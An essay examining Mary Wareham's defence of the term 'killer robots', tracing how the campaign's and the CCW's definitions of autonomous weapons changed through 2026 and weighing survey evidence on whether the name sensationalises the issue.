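# Mary Wareham's Defense of the Term "Killer Robots"

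## What "killer robots" and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" refer to

Mary Wareham is a disarmament campaigner from New Zealand. From October 2012 until March 2021 she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Governments discuss much the same weapons as "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The two terms don't mean exactly the same thing, and the meaning of each has shifted since 2013.

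Wareham worked on treaties covering landmines and cluster munitions before she turned to killer robots. According to her Human Rights Watch profile, *Mary Wareham*, she began working on landmines in 1996, when she started helping Jody Williams coordinate the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Williams and the campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. At Human Rights Watch from 1998 to 2006, Wareham set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, a research project that checks whether states comply with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. She then worked for Oxfam New Zealand, where she contributed to the adoption of the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. She is now deputy director of the Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division at Human Rights Watch.

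The campaign grew out of a meeting in October 2012. In *Passing the Baton*, her farewell message as coordinator, Wareham recalled that Human Rights Watch had invited a dozen activists to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence. They agreed to work for a preemptive ban on "fully autonomous weapons", one that states would adopt before anyone used such weapons. Seven organisations founded the coalition and launched it publicly in April 2013. It had 172 member organisations when Wareham left and now has more than 250, under the shorter name Stop Killer Robots.

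Most of its lobbying has focused on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. The states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Wareham knew this rule from her earlier work. In her introduction to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit*, a handbook for activists updated in February 2020, she pointed out that the CCW had failed on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions, and that states had gone outside it to ban both.

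### The official term

The name LAWS entered the CCW in November 2013. France, which held the chair that year, proposed talks on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", a phrase that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) explained as "so-called 'killer robots'". The 117 states then party to the convention accepted the proposal on 15 November, as Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported that day. They scheduled a four-day meeting of experts for the following May but did not define the weapons.

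Informal meetings ran until 2016, when the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. Delegations to the group disagreed about the word "lethal" in its title. According to a summary of the 2018 discussions by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), some considered lethality essential because the mandate specified it, while others wanted the word examined further. Delegations also disagreed about whether the talks should cover existing weapons.

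By the end of 2025, the word "lethal" did almost nothing to limit what the GGE on LAWS's draft text counted as a LAWS. The December version of the *Rolling text* (2025), which the group's Dutch chair kept revising, characterised a LAWS as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A sub-paragraph specified that the possibility of using a system merely to injure people or damage objects did not exclude it from the category. The chair had also deleted an earlier passage defining "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. All of this was provisional, since the group worked on the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did.

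The group restored the reference to death in its final report, which it adopted on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", again without intervention by a human operator.

States now have an agreed definition only in a weak sense, since they have agreed on a description in a report but have not put a definition into any treaty. An Agence France-Presse story in Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed "on a text defining" the weapons. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript of the session, the chair more cautiously called paragraph 25 "a working characterization", and Türkiye's delegate said for the record that it is descriptive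 and leaves future understandings open. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), judged the formula a mixed success that leaves key questions unresolved.

The word "lethal" matters most for force that hurts without killing. Noel Sharkey of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the campaign, warned in the campaign's 2020 kit that some companies were already fitting unmanned machines with Tasers and pepper spray. A description that depends on loss of life does not obviously cover a machine that picks people out of a crowd and stuns them. The chair partly addressed this by saying that the words "is capable of" govern the whole of paragraph 25, so the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. On that reading, a weapon that can kill is a LAWS even when it only wounds, while weapons that can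 never kill are excluded.

### How the campaign's own meaning moved

The Stop Killer Robots campaign has used plain and technical language together from the start. Just before the 2013 decision, its *Seize the opportunity for action* described future weapons that would select and engage targets without human intervention once activated, and called them "fully autonomous". A few days later, its *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) welcomed talks on "fully autonomous weapons" and put the official term in quotation marks.

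In her signed introduction to the 2020 kit, Wareham wrote that the campaign was working for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and she gave "LAWS", "autonomous weapons systems" and "killer robots" as other names for them. Other contributors to the kit did the same.

That is convenient for a campaigning handbook, but the terms do not all suggest the same machine. "Fully autonomous weapons" suggests machines entirely outside human control, and the campaign described them as a future development. "Autonomous weapons systems" is broader and can include weapons that armies already own. The British organisation Article 36 was using the broader term as early as 2013. Its memorandum for CCW delegates that year, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, urged states to settle what was acceptable in the use of such systems and to reserve the preemptive ban for unacceptable systems.

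Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions* defines an autonomous weapons system as any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, so that for some period after activation it can strike without direct human approval. The campaign now reserves the term "killer robots" for two kinds of these systems, those that target people and those that nobody can use with meaningful human control. In the campaign's view, such control depends on whether commanders understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, and does not require a person to approve each strike.

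The campaign's demand changed along with the definition. It now wants a treaty that prohibits killer robots in this narrower sense and regulates all other autonomous weapons systems, with rules on predictability, understandability, and how long and over what area a weapon may operate. The campaign says it is not asking for a full "ban" because a mixture of prohibitions and regulations can cover more weapons than a prohibition alone. This is plausible, because a total ban wide enough to include every sensor-triggered weapon would include many that states have no intention of giving up.

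Wareham's statements as coordinator use the term in its older sense. Her farewell message still looked forward to "an international treaty banning killer robots", with no indication that the phrase meant only some autonomous weapons. The campaign kept the slogan after changing its policy. The web page of Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*, from November 2026, still has a menu with a call to support "a global ban on killer robots". That is consistent with the new policy, because the class of weapons to ban is now smaller, but someone who learned the phrase from the 2020 kit could not tell that its meaning had narrowed. The campaign also doesn't always keep to its own definition. In the same answers that narrow the term, it describes a 2023 General Assembly resolution on LAWS as the first "UN resolution on killer robots".

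### Four systems under each definition

Four examples show where the definitions differ: a munition that homes in on radars, a sentry gun that fires on people on its own, the same gun loaded with non-lethal rounds, and software that recommends targets to a human commander. The 2013 mandate contains no definition, so it can't be used to classify them. No official body has ruled on these cases, so each entry in the table is an interpretation of the published wording.

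| System | Campaign, 2013 to 2020: fully autonomous weapon, or killer robot | LAWS, December 2025 draft | LAWS, September 2026 report | Campaign now: autonomous weapons system | Campaign now: killer robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-homing munition | Yes on the wording, though the campaign had future weapons in mind | Yes | Yes, if it can kill and it picks the particular radar | Yes | Only if nobody can use it with meaningful human control |
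| Sentry gun, live rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentry gun, non-lethal rounds | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Target-recommending software | No | No | No, while a person decides on each strike | No | No |

A crew launches the munition towards an area, where it detects a radar's emissions and dives without anyone approving the final strike. Weapons like this select and attack targets in the plain sense of the words, but they have existed for decades, so they fit awkwardly into a campaign against future weapons. Under the September 2026 text, whether they count as LAWS depends largely on who chose the target. The chair distinguished a category of targets, within which the system finds the object to hit, from a specific group that personnel have identified, such as one formation. A munition set to strike any radar of a given type therefore looks like a LAWS, while one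 sent against a battery that planners have already located may not be.

The campaign today would favor regulating this munition rather than prohibiting it, unless, for example, it loitered so long over so wide an area that its users could not know what it would hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a similar position. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC prefers the term "autonomous weapon systems" and lists military radars among the objects that such weapons can attack with significantly less risk to civilians.

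The sentry gun with live rounds falls under every definition, but the definitions have very different consequences. The campaign wants to prohibit the gun, while classifying it as a LAWS doesn't determine whether an army may use it. The draft before the experts in August 2026 prohibited LAWS that cannot comply with the laws of war. The ICRC objected that the draft did not prohibit systems that target people as such, and proposed outlawing any LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The proposal would cover this gun, but it applies only to weapons that already count as LAWS.

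If the gun is loaded with pepper pellets instead of live rounds, it is harder to say whether the official definition covers it. The December 2025 draft did, because it required only that the system engage a target. Under the September text, the answer depends on whether the capability to kill belongs to the gun, which could still take live rounds, or to the gun as loaded. The chair's emphasis on capability over purpose favours the first reading, though a launcher that could hold only pepper pellets would probably not be covered. The ammunition doesn't matter under the campaign's definition, which requires force against people, not death. A "killer robot" therefore need not be able to kill anyone, and in this one respect the lurid term covers more than the diplomatic one.

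Software that only recommends targets falls outside all the definitions so long as a person really decides on each attack. The campaign classes Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems and the United States' Project Maven as data processing and leaves them out of the treaty it wants. It objects to them on other grounds, including "digital dehumanisation", its term for reducing people to data that others then use to harm them. The boundary of the official category is less certain. In EJIL: Talk!, Sari argued that the words "operating together" and "capable" could cover parts of a network that merely might feed a targeting cycle. If an army connected the same software to a gun that fired without approval, the software could become a component of a LAWS.

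### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' report. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced it, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

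While diplomats negotiated over a verb, news outlets and advocacy groups used a range of names for the weapons. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opened its story with "AI-powered killer robots and drones" and used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the next paragraph. It put no quotation marks around the campaign's phrase. In September, Agence France-Presse had led with the official term and attributed the phrase "killer robots" to critics of the weapons. Human Rights Watch, Wareham's employer, used the phrase in the headline *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and the official name in the summary underneath. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, used a stronger term in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*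 (2026).

The campaign used drier language than any of them. Its headline halfway through the week was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In the passage of its closing press release that Løvold quoted, the executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". On the day the talks ended, a news agency was using "killer robots" in its own voice, while the head of Stop Killer Robots had chosen words close to the diplomats'. Her words also covered more technology than the campaign's definitions do, since AI in the targeting cycle can include the recommendation software that the coalition does not count as a weapon.

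## Wareham's reasons for saying "killer robots"

Disarmament groups avoided the subject of killer robots before they adopted the phrase. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who interviewed campaigners and attended their events, describes this in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). Journalists had been referring to "The Terminator" and "Battlestar Galactica" in their reporting on military robotics since at least 2007. When the scientists and philosophers of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because of that hype. Campaigners worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood-style fears.

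Noel Sharkey, who co-founded the committee in 2009, remembered these as wasted years. He and his colleagues gave speeches and wrote op-eds, but nothing came of them. *Attack of the Killer Robots* (Topol, 2016), a BuzzFeed profile of Wareham and her colleagues, quotes him as saying, "We could not have the international discussion going at all."

Human Rights Watch dropped this caution in November 2012, when it and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. The phrase was already in use, and Human Rights Watch's press release introduced fully autonomous weapons as "sometimes called 'killer robots'". The end of the release used the phrase without the inner quotation marks, quoting a demand for action "before killer robots cross the line from science fiction to feasibility" from Steve Goose, the head of the organization's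 arms division and Wareham's boss. Goose used the comparison with science fiction, which other groups had feared, to argue for acting quickly.

Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, defended this approach to Carpenter with a lesson from Tyrion Lannister, a character in "Game of Thrones": "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". Garlasco thought people would have science fiction in mind even if campaigners never mentioned it. If campaigners mentioned it early, they could drop it and talk about the real world. Carpenter also concluded that the campaign had adopted the name in response to existing sensational coverage.

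Wareham's own explanation was less defensive than Garlasco's. He was describing people who already had the wrong kind of attention, whereas she said that Human Rights Watch had wanted more attention. The two accounts can be reconciled, because the roboticists had plenty of headlines before 2012 but no governments were discussing the problem.

### Attention, conversation and embarrassment

In 2014 Wareham discussed the title of a Human Rights Watch report with Rose Eveleth, whose article for The Atlantic also appeared in Nextgov as *So What Exactly Is a 'Killer Robot'?* Wareham said Human Rights Watch had used "killer robots" in the title "to be provocative and get attention". She called this "shameless campaigning and advocacy", but added that the campaigners were trying to focus on real-life problems and that killer robots "seemed to be a good way to begin the dialogue". She was explaining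 only the report's title, but her reasoning also applies to the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Early reactions to the campaign were unflattering. Topol admitted that she had laughed at the campaigners when they went public and that they had seemed insane. Wareham recalled that when the New York Times first quoted the campaign, it "squished" her between the Tea Party and Code Pink, as if the paper had set out to interview all the radicals. She seems not to have minded much. In May 2014, when diplomats first met on the subject in Geneva, the Wall Street Journal ran a story headlined "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN", illustrated with a still from "RoboCop".

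Wareham found such publicity useful. In her introduction to the Stop Killer Robots handbook, she wrote that governments never act without pressure from civil society, and that creating this pressure requires "leveraging media interest". She also connected publicity to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war. It provides that where no treaty covers a problem, people remain under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, Human Rights Watch* (Wareham, 2014), addressed to diplomats at the end of the May 2014 meeting, she welcomed several countries' acknowledgment of the clause. Her next sentence cited "strong media coverage and intense interest on social media" as a sign of widespread public interest.

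This is a clever move, but I would not lean on it.

 

The fact that journalists enjoy a catchy name doesn't show what the public's conscience dictates. Still, the clause gave a campaign that relied largely on legal arguments a respectable reason to want press coverage.

The name also started conversations, including with people whose governments opposed the campaign. During the April 2016 meeting in Geneva, Topol was sitting with Wareham outside the hall when Michael Meier, the head of the United States delegation, walked past and flashed one of the campaign's stickers. A Defense Department representative then interrupted their conversation to ask for one too. Wareham told Topol that a German delegate had collected stickers for his five teenagers, who used them as "Keep Out" signs on their bedroom doors, and that another diplomat kept some on her desk to show people. "That's honestly part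 of the reason why we did this," Wareham said, "to get attention, to have a conversation starter."

Her "this" could mean the stickers or the slogan printed on them, but the difference hardly matters because the slogan is what made people want the stickers. The episode is good evidence that officials found the phrase funny and harmless enough to carry around, but not that it changed their minds. At the same meeting, the United States suggested that autonomy in weapons would reduce civilian casualties.

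A loose name helped keep the conversation broad. Wareham told Eveleth that there had been "a push away from" a single definition, and Eveleth attributed this partly to the different goals of the organisations involved. One newcomer, Clearpath Robotics, was a Canadian company that supplied the Canadian and American militaries and pledged in August 2014 not to build killer robots. Its chief technology officer, Ryan Gariepy, found the phrase a little sensationalist and not very specific, but was willing to use it if society needed it to address the issue.

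Wareham's boldest claim for the name was that "no government wants to be seen as pro-killer-robot". An official can defend an "autonomous weapons system" as fast or accurate, but has to dispute the name before defending a "killer robot". The first meeting in Geneva roughly fit her claim, since she observed in her closing statement that no country had vigorously argued for using the weapons. This may also have been because the weapons were thought to be still in the future and few governments had worked out a policy on them.

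### What governments did instead

Governments soon found that they could avoid supporting killer robots without agreeing to a ban. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, the head of Germany's cyber command, said that Germany had "no intention of procuring" fully autonomous weapons. Some people took this as German support for a ban. Wareham (2018) called such statements a step in the right direction, but insisted that saying you don't intend to acquire the weapons is different from committing to a binding treaty. She also thought it was unclear what Germany, Britain and others meant by fully autonomous weapons, and how much human control they considered necessary.

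Wareham had grown impatient by the time of her interview for SafeGround's podcast episode *Mary Wareham on the Killer Robot Campaign* (2020). She described governments as "basically denying" that they were producing or developing such weapons, and asked, "what's your problem with a preemptive ban?" Her question is reasonable, since a state that will never build a weapon seems to lose nothing by promising not to. But a state might want to keep the option of building one later, or fear that the treaty's definition would cover weapons it already owns, and a denial commits it to nothing on either point.

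Wareham then said she was hearing from the French defence industry that companies would not build a fully autonomous weapon but would build a system to defend against one. It was good that nobody admitted to developing the weapons, she said, "but really we're playing with words at this point". The campaign had contributed to this wordplay. She had explained earlier in the interview that it was careful to oppose future systems and not "these existing ones that are out there today". A government could therefore own a munition that found and attacked radars by itself and still deny, fairly plausibly, that it had any fully autonomous weapons.

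She also noticed that manufacturers had removed material from their websites and that some large contractors had adopted the campaign's language of human control. She credited the campaign with making companies nervous about the word "autonomous". The campaign did affect marketing, but a company can stop advertising full autonomy without making its weapons any less autonomous.

The number of states calling for a ban supports the same conclusion. It rose from 14 at the end of the April 2016 meeting to 22 in early 2018 and 30 by September 2020. In 2016 Wareham described the supporters as "mostly developing countries and the Holy See" and said that the campaign needed a Western country. In 2020, the only European supporters she could name were the Holy See and Austria. In the campaign's handbook, she listed Israel, Russia, South Korea, Britain and the United States as having explicitly rejected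 proposals for a treaty. This evidence does not isolate the influence of the name, but it does show that her claim was narrower than it sounds, since governments' reluctance to praise killer robots did not stop several of them from opposing a treaty against them.

### A campaign without victims

In her earlier campaigns, Wareham could show people what a weapon had done. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions built a pyramid of shoes in front of the United Nations in Geneva. They also put up the Broken Chair, a sculpture almost 40 feet tall with one leg missing, which still stands there. Topol pointed out that a campaign to ban a weapon before anyone uses it has no casualties to show.

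The name may have filled this gap, since "killer" implies someone killed and the phrase gives people something to picture when there are no photographs. This is an inference; Wareham did not give it as a reason, and Topol did not suggest it. When Wareham compared the two campaigns in 2020, she treated the lack of victims as an advantage. Landmines had killed or maimed hundreds of thousands of people before states banned them, she said, and the chance to act earlier was one of the "big attractions" of the work.

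An incident during the 2016 meeting also counts against the inference, at least as an account of Wareham's intent. She told Topol that an Israeli-made Harop, a munition that normally homes in on radars, had hit a bus full of Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh. By Topol's account, it killed seven people. Nobody was sure what mode the weapon had been in or why it had struck a bus. Wareham could have applied the name to a weapon that had killed people, but she was careful to say, "We're not saying it's a killer robot."

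Topol asked whether the campaign now had its first victims. Wareham said she didn't know. She explained that campaigners had been nervous about getting the talks started, and governments were nervous about existing systems. "But if you start off like that you can't get anywhere," she said. Her restraint was partly tactical, since she expected to begin "pointing out the contradictions" once the talks were under way.

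### Keeping the Terminator out

The name Wareham had chosen invited comparisons with films, and she spent years distancing the campaign from the Terminator. She told Carpenter that the campaign had disavowed it in its first press release and was still repeating the point. She blamed the "silly headlines" on media that "haven't grown up on this issue yet". The campaign responded with humour, saying "we love robots. Just don't weaponize them."

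As a joke, campaigners had a friendly remote-controlled robot named David Wreckham hand out bumper stickers in Parliament Square at the London launch in April 2013. According to Carpenter, they chose this mascot and a plain logo of gears and crosshairs after careful deliberation about how to separate their issue from Hollywood. Wareham wrote in 2018 that the campaign understood the need for "striking visuals" but avoided depicting fully autonomous weapons in humanoid form, because that would confuse science fiction with actual trends and encourage people to think of the weapons as human.

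Wareham also had a substantive reason to care about this. Her case against autonomous weapons depends largely on machines that lack the intelligence and skill that make the Terminator frightening. On the podcast she doubted that anyone could program the laws of war into a weapon, and predicted that "stupid" autonomous weapons would arrive before the "super smart" ones. She wanted people to worry about a sensor mistaking a civilian for a soldier, but an audience that pictures a thinking machine may worry about robots rebelling instead.

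This also explains her discomfort with Sophia, a humanoid show robot that opened the artificial intelligence panel in Munich in 2018. Referring to herself in the third person, Wareham wrote that the campaign's coordinator had shared the stage "with some reluctance". Sophia recited scripted answers to questions the organisers already had, then invited Wareham to the stage with the words, "Please let me assure you that I am not a killer robot." Wareham replied drily in her article that the campaign had never claimed Sophia was anything. Her serious complaint was that Sophia's makers had designed it to seem intelligent, so that people with little experience of robots might think it more sophisticated than it was.

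The campaign sometimes engaged with films. In February 2014 it published an unsigned review of the "RoboCop" remake, *'RoboCop' hits the right messages*. Carpenter credits the review to Wareham in the references of her journal article *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). In the film, a company sells drones and robots abroad but cannot sell them to American police because a law preemptively bans them. The reviewer linked scenes from the film to the campaign's concerns, using a machine that kills a child holding a kitchen knife to illustrate unreliable technology and a huge Chinese factory to illustrate proliferation. The reviewer also pointed out that the film sometimes blurs the difference between remote-controlled drones and fully autonomous weapons, and that the real Congress had never debated the issue.

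If Wareham did write this review, it is in tension with her complaint about silly headlines seven months later. The review mostly uses the film's plot to discuss accountability, without claiming that the film's robots are coming. But it also calls those machines "killer robots", without quotation marks, which gave readers some reason to picture RoboCop when they heard the campaign's name.

Human Rights Watch (2014) handled the same material more cautiously that August, in almost exactly the way Garlasco recommended. It began its article with the centenary of the First World War, then turned to science fiction, citing Daniel Suarez's drone novel "Kill Decision" and the new "RoboCop". It immediately conceded, "We can't say these represent accurate depictions of future fighting", and then moved to real machines, including a Samsung sentry robot on the border between the two Koreas.

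### Press releases and diplomatic statements

Carpenter found that campaigners used different terms for different audiences. They put "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it, but spoke to governments and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". She reported that no campaigner mentioned RoboCop or the Terminator when addressing delegates at the May 2014 meeting.

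Wareham's statements only partly support this. On the opening day, Wareham (2014), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, used the careful diplomatic language Carpenter described, calling for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons, also described at this meeting as 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'". Three days later, in the closing statement, Wareham said "fully autonomous weapons" five times and "killer robots" three times, not counting the coalition's name. In October, Wareham (2014), in *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee*, began with the campaign's technical definition and later used each phrase twice.

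In these speeches, Wareham used "fully autonomous weapons" whenever she asked states to ban the weapons or develop a national policy on them. She mostly used "killer robots" to name the topic of the talks, but also to make the moral point that such machines could take human life without respecting it. Her press quotations mixed the terms too. In a release from Human Rights Watch (2013), she warned of the dangers of "fully autonomous weapons" in one sentence and called for wider participation in "deliberations about killer robots" in the next. She used both terms in person with diplomats as well as in the press, though in different proportions.

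Wareham gave all of these explanations and speeches while she was coordinator. Her employer, Human Rights Watch, still uses both "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons". It used "Killer Robots" in a headline in September 2026, but two months later the headline and summary of its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) used "autonomous weapons" instead.

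## The charge of sensationalism and the evidence on it

Gregory McNeal attacked the name in Forbes on 27 February 2013, before the campaign had launched. He complained that Human Rights Watch's approach was "premised on using scare tactics", and that "the killer robots meme" was central to it even though the issues were "highly complex". Some critics have worried instead that the name makes people laugh, and others object that nobody can tell which weapons it covers.

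### Whether the name frightens people

The campaign faced the charge of scaremongering again in Geneva in May 2014, at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who defends such weapons, criticised the coalition for relying on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy began his slideshow with an image from "Terminator 2" and promised an "objective" view instead of "demonizing" the weapons. Carpenter reported both remarks in Good Authority and took Melzer's as a veiled jab at the campaigners. She also observed that the speakers who brought up science fiction were trying to dismiss the coalition. That is a fair debating point, but it doesn't answer McNeal's concern, which was about the public.

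Carpenter had already tried to answer him with a survey. She argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that his charge makes sense only if people fear the weapons more when they are called killer robots. In May 2013 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans two questions for her. For each question, half read a plain wording and half read a more dramatic one. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) gives the wordings and the combined results.

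| Question | Plain wording | Dramatic wording | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend toward using these weapons in war | "robotic weapons" | "lethal robots" | 26% favour, 55% oppose, 18% not sure |
| A campaign for a treaty | an unnamed campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" | the same campaign under its own name, with "Killer Robots" in it | 53% support, 19% oppose, 28% not sure |

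The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and Carpenter said the small difference was within the survey's margin of error. In a university press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), she said that people are scared by the idea of taking humans out of the loop and are "not simply scared of the label".

The survey could have missed a modest effect. With 500 people in each group and opinion near 50%, simple random sampling would give a 95% margin on the difference between the groups of 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6 percentage points. YouGov's stated margin of 3.6 points for the full 1,000 is slightly wider than simple random sampling would give, and it implies a margin of about 7 points on the difference. The survey would have missed a real effect of 6 points at least half the time. Only an effect of about 9 points or more would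 have had at least an 80% chance of being detected.

These results can't show that the name has no effect, because they don't rule out a shift of 5 points, which would matter to anyone running a campaign. They are still awkward for McNeal. Even if the dramatic wording had added 10 points of opposition, which the survey would probably have detected, about half of the people who read the plain wording would still have opposed the weapons, compared with about a quarter who favoured them.

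The two wordings were also more similar than the press release suggests. The question about the weapons themselves never used "killer robots", although the press release describes a choice between that term and "fully autonomous weapons". Everyone who answered that question had also just read a sentence about "robotic weapons" that can choose targets and fire without a human in the loop. "Killer robots" appeared only in the second question, as part of the coalition's name, next to an explanation that the campaign wanted human involvement in every decision to take a life. Carpenter therefore tested whether the label adds anything once people know what the weapons do, not how it affects people who see it in a headline without an explanation.

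The same survey also tested for a "Terminator" effect. Half of the respondents gave their opinion of the weapons after saying which blockbuster films they had seen, and half gave it before. Carpenter reported in 2014 that neither being reminded of the films nor having seen them had a significant effect on opinions.

She and a colleague, Kevin Young, returned to the subject in a 2018 article for International Studies Quarterly, which they summarised in Good Authority. They again found no overall effect from the label or from the film questions. The exception was people who had seen the most science fiction, who were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The sample size and design match the 2013 survey, so this looks like a closer analysis of the same answers rather than a second experiment.

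The finding about fans is fragile because it depends on a small part of the sample, and people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from everyone else in other ways. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has wondered whether people would fear them if science fiction "had not primed us with visions of killer robots", in a passage of his book quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018). The answers that Carpenter's respondents wrote in their own words suggest that most people still would, since few mentioned science fiction. Opponents wrote about malfunctions, machines' lack of a conscience, and dictators who might use the weapons against their own people.

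### What does change people's minds

Opinion does change when people learn something new about the weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, asked Americans a version of Carpenter's question, but gave some of them extra context, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or be more effective than the alternatives. Among those given no extra context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual", and that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the Martens Clause, the provision on public conscience that Wareham had cited in Geneva.

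Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva (2016) that Horowitz had tested only arguments in the weapons' favour. She argued that opposition might have risen instead if he had told people about robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. More fundamentally, she thought he had measured when people will set their moral concerns aside, and so had learned little about their consciences. Horowitz (2016) replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had chosen favourable arguments because her survey had already found opposition and he wanted to see how firm it was. He agreed that negative information would probably increase opposition, and acknowledged that his convenience sample did not represent the whole population.

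Carpenter has the stronger argument about the Martens Clause, because people can still object to a weapon on moral grounds when its benefits tempt them to accept it. But Horowitz's approach is closer to a real political debate, since a government that wants these weapons will certainly say that they save soldiers' lives. He varied what people learned about the weapons while keeping the name the same. His results and Carpenter's together suggest that a defence ministry would gain more by promising fewer dead soldiers than by complaining about the campaign's slogan.

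Pollsters have also found opposition without using the slogan. The campaign commissioned an Ipsos poll of 26 countries in December 2018 that asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term diplomats use. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of respondents opposed the use of these weapons and 22% supported it.

More recent studies have varied the weapon or the situation, but not the name. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of artificial intelligence. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an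 aggressive state. The risk affected support similarly in all four countries, but the type of enemy had no significant effect. Carpenter's survey still seems to be the only published experiment on the name.

One result from the nine-country survey complicates the idea that fear helps the campaign. Jungherr and his co-authors expected people who saw artificial intelligence as risky to be less supportive of its military uses, but found them more supportive. They suggest that some people may see the risks as a reason for their own country to have the technology. This is a correlation across all six uses, most of which nobody would call killer robots. Still, fear might lead voters to support a treaty or to want their country to get the weapons first.

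### Whether any diplomat objected

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian disarmament ambassador who chaired the 2017 talks, came closest of any diplomat to criticising the name in public. As the talks ended that November, he told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." He also warned against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue", a remark quoted in The Guardian's *'Robots are not taking over,' says head of UN body* (2017). The Future of Life Institute had just launched "Slaughterbots", a short film about swarms of killer drones, at an event the campaign hosted alongside the talks.

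Gill was more specific the following August, when he said in The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) that images of "Terminators or drones going berserk" did not help an advanced conversation, and that "making policy out of fear is not a good idea". When the interviewer asked about the campaign itself, he declined to comment.

In these remarks, Gill objected to the imagery and the mood, but not to the words "killer robots". Dent-Spargo (2018), in *Killer Robots Taking Over?*, called the campaign's term "almost inflammatory". This was the journalist's own judgement, but it is easily mistaken for Gill's because it directly follows a paraphrase of Gill. No diplomat seems to have criticised the phrase on the record, though some may well have done so in private.

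António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has by contrast endorsed the term. "Let us call them what they are: killer robots," he said in Geneva in July 2026, according to OODA Loop's *‘Killer Robots’ Must Be Banned, U.N. Secretary-General Says*. He wants a ban and doesn't have to negotiate one on behalf of a government, so he can speak more bluntly than the chair of a meeting that works by consensus.

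His remark implies that the official name is a euphemism. The Scientific American editorial *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* also described "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as "a more anodyne term". In Nextgov, Eveleth noted that the United States once named a nuclear missile the "Peacekeeper", and cited the researcher Charles Kauffman's argument that more powerful weapons get more demure names. The comparison is a little unfair to the diplomats, since "lethal" is not a demure word. But critics who want campaigners to give up an emotive name should also explain why militaries may choose soothing ones.

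### Whether it makes the subject silly

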